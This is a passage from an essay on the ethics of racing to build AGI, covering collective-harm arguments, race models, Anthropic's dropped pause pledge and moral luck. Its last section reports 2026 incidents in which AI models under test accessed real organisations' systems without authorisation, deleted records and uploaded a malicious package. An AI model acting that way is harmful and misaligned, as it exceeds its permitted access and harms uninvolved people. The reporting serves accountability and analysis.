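A withdrawal could also influence people outside the company. One participant argued that if Anthropic closed a business worth billions of dollars because it might cause extinction, the public and its rivals' employees would take the danger more seriously. Another doubted that rivals would change course. Nobody has tried it, so both are guessing. Companies can at least stop briefly and still compete. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and then resumed under tighter controls.

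Even if a rival really would take the company's place, the weak form also needs the moral premise that an act can't be wrong because of a risk it doesn't increase. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist considering a job developing chemical and biological weapons. In his best-known case, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

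The case is a good reply to a developer that calls the risk it adds too small to matter. But each bandit takes some food, whereas a developer using the weak form claims to add nothing. Derek Parfit discussed a closer parallel in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, so neither made him worse off, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

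Parfit decides whose acts belong to the set by finding the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This excludes bystanders. In the earlier example of Ash, Birch and Cedar, three companies that align their systems by the same possibly flawed method, the group includes all three. The 2 percent risk would remain if one company withdrew alone but disappear if they all did, so each company belongs to the group even if the other two would deploy anyway.

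The best version of the weak form is a developer's objection that the gunmen gain nothing worth having, while its own system could bring people real benefits at no extra risk. If the other companies were certain to continue whatever Ash did, Ash's withdrawal would deprive its customers of a useful product and protect nobody. Under Parfit's principle, what the three companies do together is wrong, but it's less clear that one of them must make a pointless sacrifice. The principle does require Ash to ask whether all three could stop together, which the weak form gives it no reason to do. And if Ash gains only its own profit, it is in much the same position as a gunman who was paid to fire.

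### Murder and surgery

The strong form avoids this difficulty, because a company that lowers the total risk does make people better off. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gave the example of someone at Anthropic who might believe that the chance of doom is 15 percent if Anthropic builds AGI and 30 percent if another company does. Another commenter replied that this leaves out how likely Anthropic is to build AGI first, and whether other companies would then refrain from building their own.

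Both omissions matter. If Anthropic has a 20 percent chance of being first and the first system settles everything, the total risk is:

0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 30 = 27 percent

Anthropic's presence then lowers the risk by 3 points, not 15, and as in the earlier race between A and B, it could wipe out that gain by making the others hurry. And if Anthropic comes first but another company later builds AGI with an independent 30 percent risk, the chance of a catastrophe is:

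1 − 0.85 × 0.70 = 40.5 percent

This is worse than the 30 percent risk from the other company alone. Building a safer system first therefore helps only if it prevents the more dangerous systems or makes them safer. A company that plans to stop its rivals with its own superintelligence is also claiming a power over everyone else that nobody has given it.

Two commenters, whom others in the discussion address as Ben and Neel, disagreed about whether taking part would be justified if it reduced the expected harm. Ben imagined an assassin who is about to kill two people but offers to spare one if you kill the other. If you accept, you have still committed murder. He also argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed. On this view, building a machine that might end the world is wrong even if others are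 building one and yours is a little safer.

Neel answered that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness because it lowers the patient's overall chance of dying. If only one company could cause extinction, Neel would call it highly reckless to continue, because that company could reduce the risk to zero by stopping. When there are several companies, none of them has that option, so he wants each to do whatever lowers the risk most. He compared this with nuclear weapons, where he favours mutual disarmament but doesn't generally want one country to disarm alone.

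Ben replied that a surgeon who operates on someone without her consent does wrong, even if the odds favour the operation. He defended firm rules on the grounds that people are bad at predicting the effects of their actions, so someone who breaks a rule whenever her calculations favour it will often do more harm than someone who keeps it. He also thought that treating AGI as inevitable excuses everyone too easily, just as a general could avoid responsibility for starting a war by saying it was coming anyway. Neel's best answer was that familiar moral rules developed in situations where doing nothing usually turns out fine. With several companies racing, doing nothing could also end in extinction, so we can't assume that the usual rules still give good results.

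Ben allowed an exception. A company's position might be morally unclear, rather than plainly wrong, if it loudly told the public that it was building a potential doomsday machine and campaigned for the government to shut down the whole industry. Neel took this to mean that they agreed in principle and were only arguing about how good the reasons had to be. A third commenter said the warning was more like a request for consent, because it would give society a fair chance to stop the company.

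Neither comparison fits very well. A murderer intends a death, and no AI company does. A surgeon treats the illness that threatens the patient, whereas a developer's system protects people from rival systems only if it comes first and somehow stops them. Consent is a more serious problem for Neel. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient without consent because they can't ask her and she would presumably agree. But pollsters can ask people about AI, and most Americans who answer want companies to slow down.

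The strong form does give a company a reason it can offer to each person it endangers. If the figures above are right, everyone's risk falls from 30 percent to 27 percent. The farmer in Malawi, who has no other connection with the company, benefits as much as anyone. He could still ask whether the company had a better option. A campaign with a 10 percent chance of stopping every developer would also lower his risk to 27 percent, without anyone risking his life on his behalf. The company might answer that it can do both, and that governments listen more to a leading developer than to an outsider. Carlsmith accepts that leading companies can do unusual good, for example by sharing evidence of danger or supporting regulation. But he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do so when that would cripple its business.

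### The prisoner's dilemma

Many people in the industry describe its predicament as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among American developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

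Suppose two developers, A and B, each value their own survival at 100. Winning the race adds 15 and losing subtracts 15. If both pause, there is no risk of extinction. The risk is 10 percent if one races and 20 percent if both do. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A developer that races alone can expect 0.9 × 115 = 103.5, and its rival can expect 0.9 × 85 = 76.5. If both race, each can expect 0.8 × 100 = 80.

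| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 100, B: 100 | A: 76.5, B: 103.5 |
| A races | A: 103.5, B: 76.5 | A: 80, B: 80 |

A and B each gain by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and each ends up with 80 when they could have had 100.

Small changes in the numbers produce a different problem. If winning adds only 10, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 110 = 99, less than the 100 from pausing together. Each developer would then prefer to pause as long as the other did, and would race only if it feared the other was racing. They would still need a way to check on each other, but neither would be tempted to break an agreement that it trusted the other to keep. Since extinction would kill the winner too, the real race may be closer to this version than the developers' talk of a prisoner's dilemma suggests.

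Häggström likens the companies' behaviour to defecting every time in a prisoner's dilemma, and insists that explaining why they do it doesn't excuse them. A developer could instead follow the policy it would want everyone in its position to follow. If developers A and B reason in the same way, A can't expect to race while B pauses. Realistically, either both will pause or both will race, so A should pause.

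Carlsmith rejects this argument as a reason for Anthropic to stop alone. Statements from some companies, including some that might join the race, suggest they would continue whatever others did. Their choices don't depend on the kind of reasoning Anthropic uses, so Anthropic can't treat its own decision as a decision for them too. He allows that some theories might require Anthropic to follow the policy these rivals would adopt if they had wiser views, but he finds that less natural.

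His reply works as an objection to stopping unconditionally, but it doesn't rule out a policy of stopping if every other developer near the frontier also stops. If the determined rival is a year behind, the leaders could pause for most of that year without losing their lead, and governments might use the time to restrain the rival. Western developers who use this argument often name China as the rival. Häggström objects that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. *Against racing to AGI* argues that states that race overestimate what they would gain by winning and neglect the alternatives.

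### A model of the race

The strong form of the argument depends on how careful each developer is, which the prisoner's dilemma leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a model that includes it. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety. The fastest team builds the first AI, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus that team's level of safety.

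A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows how capable every team is. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly the value it can expect from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking is worthwhile when:

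*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without losing the race. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.3 and the lead stays the same, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

The risk also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. Suppose that enmity is 1 and that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4. If every team makes its best choice given what the others are doing, the average risks of disaster are:

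| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race to build AI more dangerous, because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead and a less careful team is more likely to overtake it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the race is also more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because teams that know the race is close take fewer safety precautions, and teams that don't know have less reason to do so.

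Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk. With five teams that know only their own capability, the risk falls from 33 percent to 4 percent if each team values a rival's safe victory at half its own instead of at nothing. This is a problem for the strong form of the argument, because a developer that uses it usually believes that a rival's victory would be very bad. In the model, that belief makes a team cut safety to win. When each new laboratory starts because its founders distrust the existing ones, both the number of teams and the enmity between them are likely to rise.

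The model doesn't refute the strong form, however. Its teams differ only in capability and care equally about avoiding a disaster. The model doesn't include a company that would refuse to cut safety even if this meant losing. Such a company's presence might lower the risk, but only if it kept refusing as it fell behind.

### Competitor clauses and Anthropic's dropped pledge

Companies have written this argument into their own rules, sometimes as a duty. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise follows naturally from the strong form of the argument, since someone who mainly wants a careful developer to win should be willing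 to help a careful rival.

Later clauses let companies do less. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful, also requires that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This condition resembles the weak form of the argument, in which what matters is whether the company adds to an existing danger. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework presents its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's precautions achieve less if others don't match them.

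Anthropic went further than its competitors in 2023, when its first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It removed this commitment in February 2026, in a revision that Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as the policy's most significant update yet.

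In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it couldn't make a strong public case for other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place. As an example, Anthropic cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

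The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) presents the main argument as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do their safety research, which could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

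The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic has also made some commitments that depend on competitors, and aims to stay in line with the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member preferred the new flexibility to "tying" the company "to the mast". But Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. Similarly, a company pledges to pause because it expects strong pressure to continue.

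In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic called it a massive change to go from an unconditional commitment to a conditional one, and said Anthropic could have made the original pledge conditional if that was what it meant. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thinks Anthropic has largely given up hard commitments, but he considers dropping a pledge openly more honest than quietly breaking it later.

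Anthropic is right that a lone pause could backfire. Its own record also suggests that rivals respond to what it does. Anthropic counts it among the policy's successes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. If a strict policy encouraged rivals to be stricter, dropping its central pledge may encourage them to be laxer, and Anthropic has to account for this in its argument for the change. The commitments that depend on competitors could help only if developers had a reliable way to check on one another, since otherwise each can keep waiting for the rest. Anthropic seems to recognise this, because it thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide whether every frontier developer's case for safety is good enough.

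### Duties that remain in a race

Even a company with a sound version of the strong form still has obligations. If it takes part only because others would build superintelligence without it, it should want everyone to stop. Carlsmith thinks that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He thinks Anthropic should be ready to support and join the right kind of effort to stop everyone until we understand far more about safety, though he doesn't conclude that it should shut down alone. In the meantime, he wants it to be extremely vigilant about the risk its own work adds.

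The leading companies have gone part of the way. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of frontier companies. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (2026) reports that senior executives at competing companies signed it. Around the same time, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios. But the signatories asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown, not to impose one. In the LessWrong discussion, a critic argued that a company that believes the strong form should say so openly and ask the US government to stop everyone, including the company itself.

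William Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher who proposed a tenfold margin of benefit over harm, also drew up rules for racing in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He defines a race by how someone justifies an action. Alice is racing Bob if her action would otherwise be bad for other people, but she believes it is justified because it improves her chance of winning and the world would be better off if she won than if Bob did. By this definition, Alice is racing even if nothing she does affects Bob's speed. Saunders asks anyone who is racing in this sense to do four things.

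A developer in a race should work out how much worse it would be for a rival to win, and weigh this against the danger of racing. Saunders thinks that some Western laboratories would handle dangerous technology more responsibly than others, but he is unsure how large the difference is and expects it to change over time. He is afraid of an authoritarian state developing the technology, but more afraid of both sides cutting corners on safety as they escalate.

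She should also keep accurate information about the race, so that she doesn't race against a rival that is only following her. A rival close behind may have got there largely by copying her, and may be unable to overtake. In a race with China, Saunders wants decisions to rest on close tracking of things like data-centre construction rather than on a vague fear of what China might do. Knowledge raises the average risk in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, which seems to count against this advice, but a leader that learns it has a large lead can take more precautions. Saunders is mostly worried about people who race without checking whether they need to.

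She should seriously try alternatives to racing. Negotiating takes few resources compared with racing, and it is certain to fail if nobody tries it. A country could attract a rival's best researchers by easing immigration for them. Companies could compete on safety and reliability instead of raw capability. Saunders even discusses sabotage, such as the wartime operations against heavy water production in Norway, which Germany could have used in its nuclear programme. He wouldn't condone sabotage of AI projects today, or by anyone but a government, but he thinks it might be better than a dangerous race if some party were behaving recklessly. In his three years at OpenAI, he saw no serious effort to follow principles like these, apart from one unsuccessful attempt at an alternative and the charter's promise to help a rival, which he considered mostly unrealistic.

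Finally, she should write down in advance the conditions under which she would stop racing, and plan how she would do it. One condition is a lead large enough that she no longer needs to hurry. Another is a change in her or her opponent that makes her victory less valuable to the world. A third, drawn from the strong form, is evidence that her presence now raises the total risk. She could stop racing without closing the company. Saunders suggests that a laboratory could turn to making its existing models more reliable and building products with them. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and do only advocacy and safety research that it shares with everyone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

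Saunders's model for an exit comes from the Manhattan Project. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, resigned in late 1944 once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. Most of his colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following August.

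## Moral luck when one developer's gamble fails and another's does not

Three hypothetical companies, Elm, Fir and Hazel, each release an AI system based on the same evidence. Each system has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and its benefits are too small to justify the risk. Elm's system causes the disaster. The other two work as their makers hoped.

Each company imposed the same ex ante risk:

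0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 expected deaths

The three companies therefore have equal shares of the risk, unlike most real developers. All three releases were wrong relative to the evidence, though only Elm's was wrong relative to the facts. The public would be far angrier with Elm, and any prosecution would probably start with Elm. But Fir and Hazel did everything Elm did, so it is hard to say why Elm should deserve more blame.

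### Nagel's control principle

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in the 1970s as moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) traces it to the Control Principle, which holds that we can judge people morally only for what depends on factors under their control. If a woman steps on your toes, you stop blaming her once you learn that somebody pushed her. It follows that we shouldn't judge two people differently if they differ only in things that neither controlled. Yet we blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose intended victim tripped as the bullet arrived.

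Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck. Resultant luck is luck in how an act turns out. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. For example, some people who collaborated with the Nazis in the 1930s might have led exemplary lives if their employers had moved them to Argentina in 1929. Constitutive luck is luck in one's character, such as being timid or selfish because of one's upbringing. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what we do, which is the problem of free will. If we apply the control principle to all four, hardly anything remains to judge. Nagel wrote that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point", and he thought the problem in a sense had no solution.

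Elm had bad resultant luck, even if nothing random happened after the release. Its system may already have had dangerous aims when training finished. For Nagel, luck depends on what the agent controls. Elm controlled whether to release the system, but with the methods it had, it could not control whether training would produce a dangerous one. Fir and Hazel were in the same position.

### More to answer for or more to blame

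Michael Zimmerman resolves the case by separating the scope of responsibility from its degree. On his view, Elm is responsible for more than the other two developers because its gamble led to a million deaths, but it is no more blameworthy, since all three took the same risk for the same reasons.

Zimmerman's distinction still allows us to treat Elm differently. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander wouldn't feel, and perhaps to want to make amends. Susan Wolf sees a "nameless virtue" in taking responsibility for the results of one's acts beyond what justice requires. Elm's directors would show it by helping the victims before a court made them. Elm's disaster is also evidence about systems like Fir's and Hazel's. If the two developers keep running their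 systems without reassessing them, they will deserve further blame that has nothing to do with luck.

David Enoch supports the same verdict with the case of a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge her choice by the odds she had, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch adds that how well people act in the circumstances they were given is a better guide to their future conduct than one result. This is a strong practical point for a regulator, which would leave two equally reckless companies in business if it closed Elm and ignored the others.

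Matt Talbert offers a different argument, which is useful when several developers contribute to one disaster. Suppose two assassins shoot a man. In one version, as with Parfit's gunmen, either bullet would have killed him, and in another, it took both. Theories of causation disagree about which version has each assassin contributing more to the death. Talbert points out that adopting a new theory of causation wouldn't change how blameworthy we think the assassins are. He concludes that the size of someone's causal contribution doesn't affect how much blame they deserve, and so neither does the outcome. If Elm's system had done its damage partly by using Fir's, experts might argue for years about which of them caused the deaths. On Talbert's view, we could judge both companies' recklessness without waiting for the answer.

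Robert Hartman, who has written a book defending moral luck, argues that this position is unstable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of three people who each plan a murder. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird blocks the bullet. Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman thinks Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although only luck separates them. Off-Target and Bulls-Eye differ by luck in much the same way, so he infers that Bulls-Eye is more blameworthy still. A flood at Hazel's data centre could similarly have stopped its launch. If we would then have blamed Hazel less than Fir, we should be willing to blame Fir less than Elm.

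One reply is that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally blameworthy. That seems right for a company too, if its board had approved the launch and only a flood prevented it. But Hartman can take the argument further back, to luck in forming the plan. *Free Will and Moral Luck* illustrates the problem with three drunk drivers: Killer, who hits a pedestrian; Merely Reckless, who doesn't; and No Start, who never gets going. If luck can't affect responsibility, and someone else is innocent only because of luck, then none of the three is responsible even for intending to drive. The same reasoning would eventually excuse everyone for everything. Anyone who rejects luck in outcomes but accepts it in circumstances therefore has to explain where they draw the line and why.

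Michael Otsuka thinks outcomes can affect blame in some cases. On his view, people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid blame entirely. A careful driver who kills a dog that runs into the road is blameless. But a reckless driver who kills a dog deserves more blame than if he had gotten home safely, because he chose the gamble. On this view, Elm is more blameworthy than Fir and Hazel. Zimmerman could again answer that this shows only that Elm is responsible for more things.

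Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, would raise the blame for lucky risk-takers to match the blame for unlucky ones. They argue that a certain kind of reckless driving is morally as bad as manslaughter, whether or not anyone dies, because the driver has accepted the risk of killing someone. "Bad luck is no excuse when it could have been reasonably foreseen", they write. They add that people cannot justify repeating an act thousands of times on the grounds that each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of tragedy.

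Critics of Fir and Hazel don't need to settle this dispute. Hartman and Otsuka think that failure can add to a gambler's blame, but not that success removes it. Both sides can therefore agree that Fir and Hazel deserve serious blame for the risk they took, while disagreeing about whether Elm deserves more.

### Outcomes as evidence of carelessness

We know the three companies had the same evidence only because that is part of the example. In real life, outsiders rarely know what a company knew or how carefully it acted, and an accident is evidence about both. Some philosophers think this explains why we blame unlucky people more. On their view, the outcome changes what we can reasonably believe about people, but not what they deserve.

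The effect can be large. Suppose outsiders think a company is equally likely to be careful, with a 1 percent risk of disaster per release, or careless, with a 10 percent risk. If a disaster happens, the probability that the company was careless becomes:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91 percent

If nothing goes wrong, it becomes:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48 percent

A disaster is therefore strong evidence against the company, whereas a single harmless release is almost no evidence in its favour. Investigators could reasonably start with Elm. But if they then found that all three companies had kept the same records and skipped the same tests, the accident would no longer be a reason to think worse of Elm than of the others.

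### Luck in being the leader

Yew, a fourth invented company, is a year behind the others. Its directors would have released a system like Elm's on the same evidence, but they don't have one. This is circumstantial luck, and it is common in AI, where only a few companies have to decide whether to release the most dangerous system of the day.

Zimmerman accepts that Yew could be just as blameworthy as Elm. In his example, George kills Henry, while Georg would freely have killed Henrik if he had been less timid or had heard the insult that would have provoked him. Zimmerman says Georg is as responsible as George, though there is nothing Georg is responsible *for*. Critics find this hard to understand, and some doubt that there is always a fact about what someone would have done. Nathan Hanna thinks that Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia but would collaborate if she found herself in something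 like Nazi Germany, is less culpable than an actual collaborator.

If Yew's directors have publicly said they would release such a system, they resemble Georg more than Jenny. If we can only guess whether they would, we should be slower to blame them. In either case, Yew has no grounds to boast about its clean record.

The leading developer, however, can't attribute its situation to luck as easily as Nagel's collaborators can. The collaborators didn't arrange to be born in Germany, but a company becomes a frontier developer by raising billions of dollars and trying to get ahead. Otsuka's idea of a chosen gamble seems to apply here too, since a company that works for years to be the first to face a dangerous decision can't complain much that others never had to face it.

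Roger Crisp argues that people who face harder moral tests are compensated, because they deserve more praise for passing and less blame for failing. Philip Swenson makes this precise by suggesting that everyone's *expected* desert is the same. Alice has a 90 percent chance of rescuing a drowning child. She earns 10 units of praise if she does and 90 units of blame if she doesn't, so her expected score is zero, the same as that of someone who never meets a drowning child. For a company with an 80 percent chance of releasing a reckless system, 10 units of blame for releasing it would have to balance 40 units of praise for holding it back. At 99 percent, 10 units of blame would have to balance 990 units of praise. It seems wrong that a company could improve its ratio of praise to blame by making its own recklessness more predictable, especially if it created the pressure that makes restraint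 so hard.

### How people judge lucky and unlucky agents

Philosophers have often assumed that most people blame the unlucky agent more. Kneer and Machery tested this assumption in *No luck for moral luck* (2019). In their first story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version he drowns, and in the other she comes back to find him standing where she left him. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong and how impermissible the mother's action was, how blameworthy she was, and how much punishment she deserved.

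In one experiment, 196 people each read only one version, and they judged the unlucky mother more harshly overall. In another, 95 people read both versions and rated both mothers. Most then gave the two the same rating, except on punishment, where a substantial minority did not. Kneer and Machery repeated the comparison with 320 people and a story about a toymaker who buys paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead, and doesn't test it. Either three children die of lead poisoning or the paint turns out to be safe. The percentages who rated the lucky and unlucky agents identically were:

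| Judgement | Mother | Toymaker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 89% | 89% |
| Blame | 87% | 83% |
| Permissibility | 96% | 90% |
| Punishment | 64% | 55% |

Kneer and Machery ran a further experiment with 566 people to study why the outcome affects people's judgments when they see only one version. Participants thought the lucky and unlucky mothers had much the same knowledge and beliefs. But those who read that the boy had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59 percent on average, compared with 47 percent among those who read that he was safe. The first group also agreed more strongly that the mother should have seen the danger. Kneer and Machery attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was once we know it happened. The bias explained most of the outcome's effect on blame but only part of its effect on punishment.

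These results suggest that Zimmerman's verdict on Elm, Fir and Hazel matches what people think on reflection. They don't prove the verdict correct, since a majority can be wrong about morality. Seeing two cases side by side may also encourage people to give consistent answers. The researchers recruited participants from an American online platform and call for tests in other cultures.

The toymaker resembles a developer that skips a safety test. The experiments suggest that people would tend to exaggerate how obvious the danger had been after a disaster and underrate the danger after a harmless release, so a company with a long run of luck could look prudent. An inquiry could counter both mistakes by presenting the failed release alongside similar ones that did no harm.

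A court might have good reasons to punish the unlucky toymaker more, such as deterring others or satisfying the families, without thinking him a worse person. Legal systems commonly punish murder more severely than attempted murder, though the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, prescribes equal punishment for the attempted and completed forms of some offences.

### Bernard Williams's painter and the founders

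Bernard Williams thought that luck could affect whether a choice was justified, not only how much blame it deserved. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. For Williams, whether the painter was justified may depend on whether he succeeds, which he can't know when he leaves. Failure would show that his choice was unjustified if he reached Tahiti and turned out to have no talent. An injury that ended his career on the journey would not show this, because he would never find out whether the project had been worthwhile.

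The founders of an AI company can look at their choice in the same way. Suppose they set out to build superintelligence safely before somebody careless does. If a recession closes the company after three years, the project remains untested. If their system escapes control, they have failed at the very thing that was supposed to justify the company. If the system is safe and cures most diseases, they may feel vindicated.

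Williams admitted that even if the painter succeeded, he might be unable to justify himself to the family he left. In a later postscript, he accepted that morality, as most people understand it, excludes luck. He placed the painter's success under a broader kind of value, which he called ethical, concerning how to live. On that reading, success could show at most that the founders' lives were well spent, not that they were entitled to risk everyone else's. Similarly, a client whose financial adviser secretly gambled their pension at a casino and doubled it might be delighted with the money and still want the adviser to lose his licence.

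The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* considers Williams's argument less successful than Nagel's. The founders have a further difficulty because, unlike the painter, who can look at his paintings, they can't tell from a safe result whether their company helped. They aimed to lower the total risk, but they may have raised it by speeding up the race and then been lucky.

### When a failed gamble leaves no survivors

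Now suppose that Elm's disaster would kill everyone. No one could then compare the unlucky company with the lucky ones, because anyone still alive would live in a world where all three had been lucky. Survivors would see the same harmless release whether the risk had been 30 percent or one in a billion. If success justified a gamble in retrospect, every such gamble that anyone judged afterwards would be justified.

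Extinction also makes Otsuka's and Hartman's extra blame useless as a deterrent, because the people who deserved it would be dead. If critics reserve their strongest condemnation for failure, developers will only ever hear the milder kind. Critics therefore have to blame developers for the full risk at or before release. The law treats drunk driving similarly, since police can arrest a drunk driver who hasn't crashed.

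Taleb and Sandis would make people who impose risks bear some of the harm themselves, which they call having skin in the game. They cite the Code of Hammurabi, written about 3,800 years ago, under which a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner was put to death. A builder knows more about the foundations than any inspector and can hide their flaws, so he needs a reason of his own to build well. Taleb and Sandis don't insist on such literal penalties and also count money and reputation as skin in the game. Modern managers often risk neither, because they collect bonuses in good years and don't pay them back after bad ones.

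AI developers know more than their inspectors too, but Hammurabi's rule works badly against extinction. The developers would die along with everyone else, so they already face the maximum penalty, and some are going ahead anyway. Taleb and Sandis also value the rule because it removes bad risk-takers, as crashes take dangerous drivers off the road, but extinction would remove careful developers along with careless ones. Any penalty meant to change a developer's behaviour has to follow from a smaller, earlier event.

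### The near misses of 2026

Several smaller failures came to light in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which it had found in August while gathering records to share with METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. In all four, a model being tested on its hacking ability had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

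In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

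The company changed its account of who or what was at fault as it learned more. In July, it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. In late August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the internet access to a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment. The September assessment withdrew the strong claim about what the models had believed and found that they had been reckless in pursuing their tasks and biased in reading the evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic still thought none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, but said Claude should behave well even when other protections fail.

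The partner may deserve some of the blame for the configuration error. But Anthropic trained the models, chose to run them without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and relied on the partner's assurance of isolation. A model's recklessness doesn't reduce the blame of the company that trained it, just as a dog's bad temper doesn't excuse an owner who left the gate open. Anthropic had also reported milder versions of the same behaviour before, so it could have foreseen something like this, though its pre-release tests had not revealed anything so severe.

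A fourth model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, provides an unusually clear case of resultant luck. It broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it eventually concluded that they were real. Anthropic then reran the model from earlier points in the incident, and on most of these reruns it continued the attack. The company concluded that the good ending "may have been a lucky outcome". A developer can sometimes replay an incident roughly as it happened, many times over, to see how often it ends in harm, which is impossible with a drunk driver's journey home. Where a developer can do this, it should judge the model by the spread of results and give little weight to the one that actually occurred.

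OpenAI had a different kind of near miss in June 2026, when one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI informed the government on September 10, according to *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026). The company said the agent had seen only aggregate data and file names, and no patient records.

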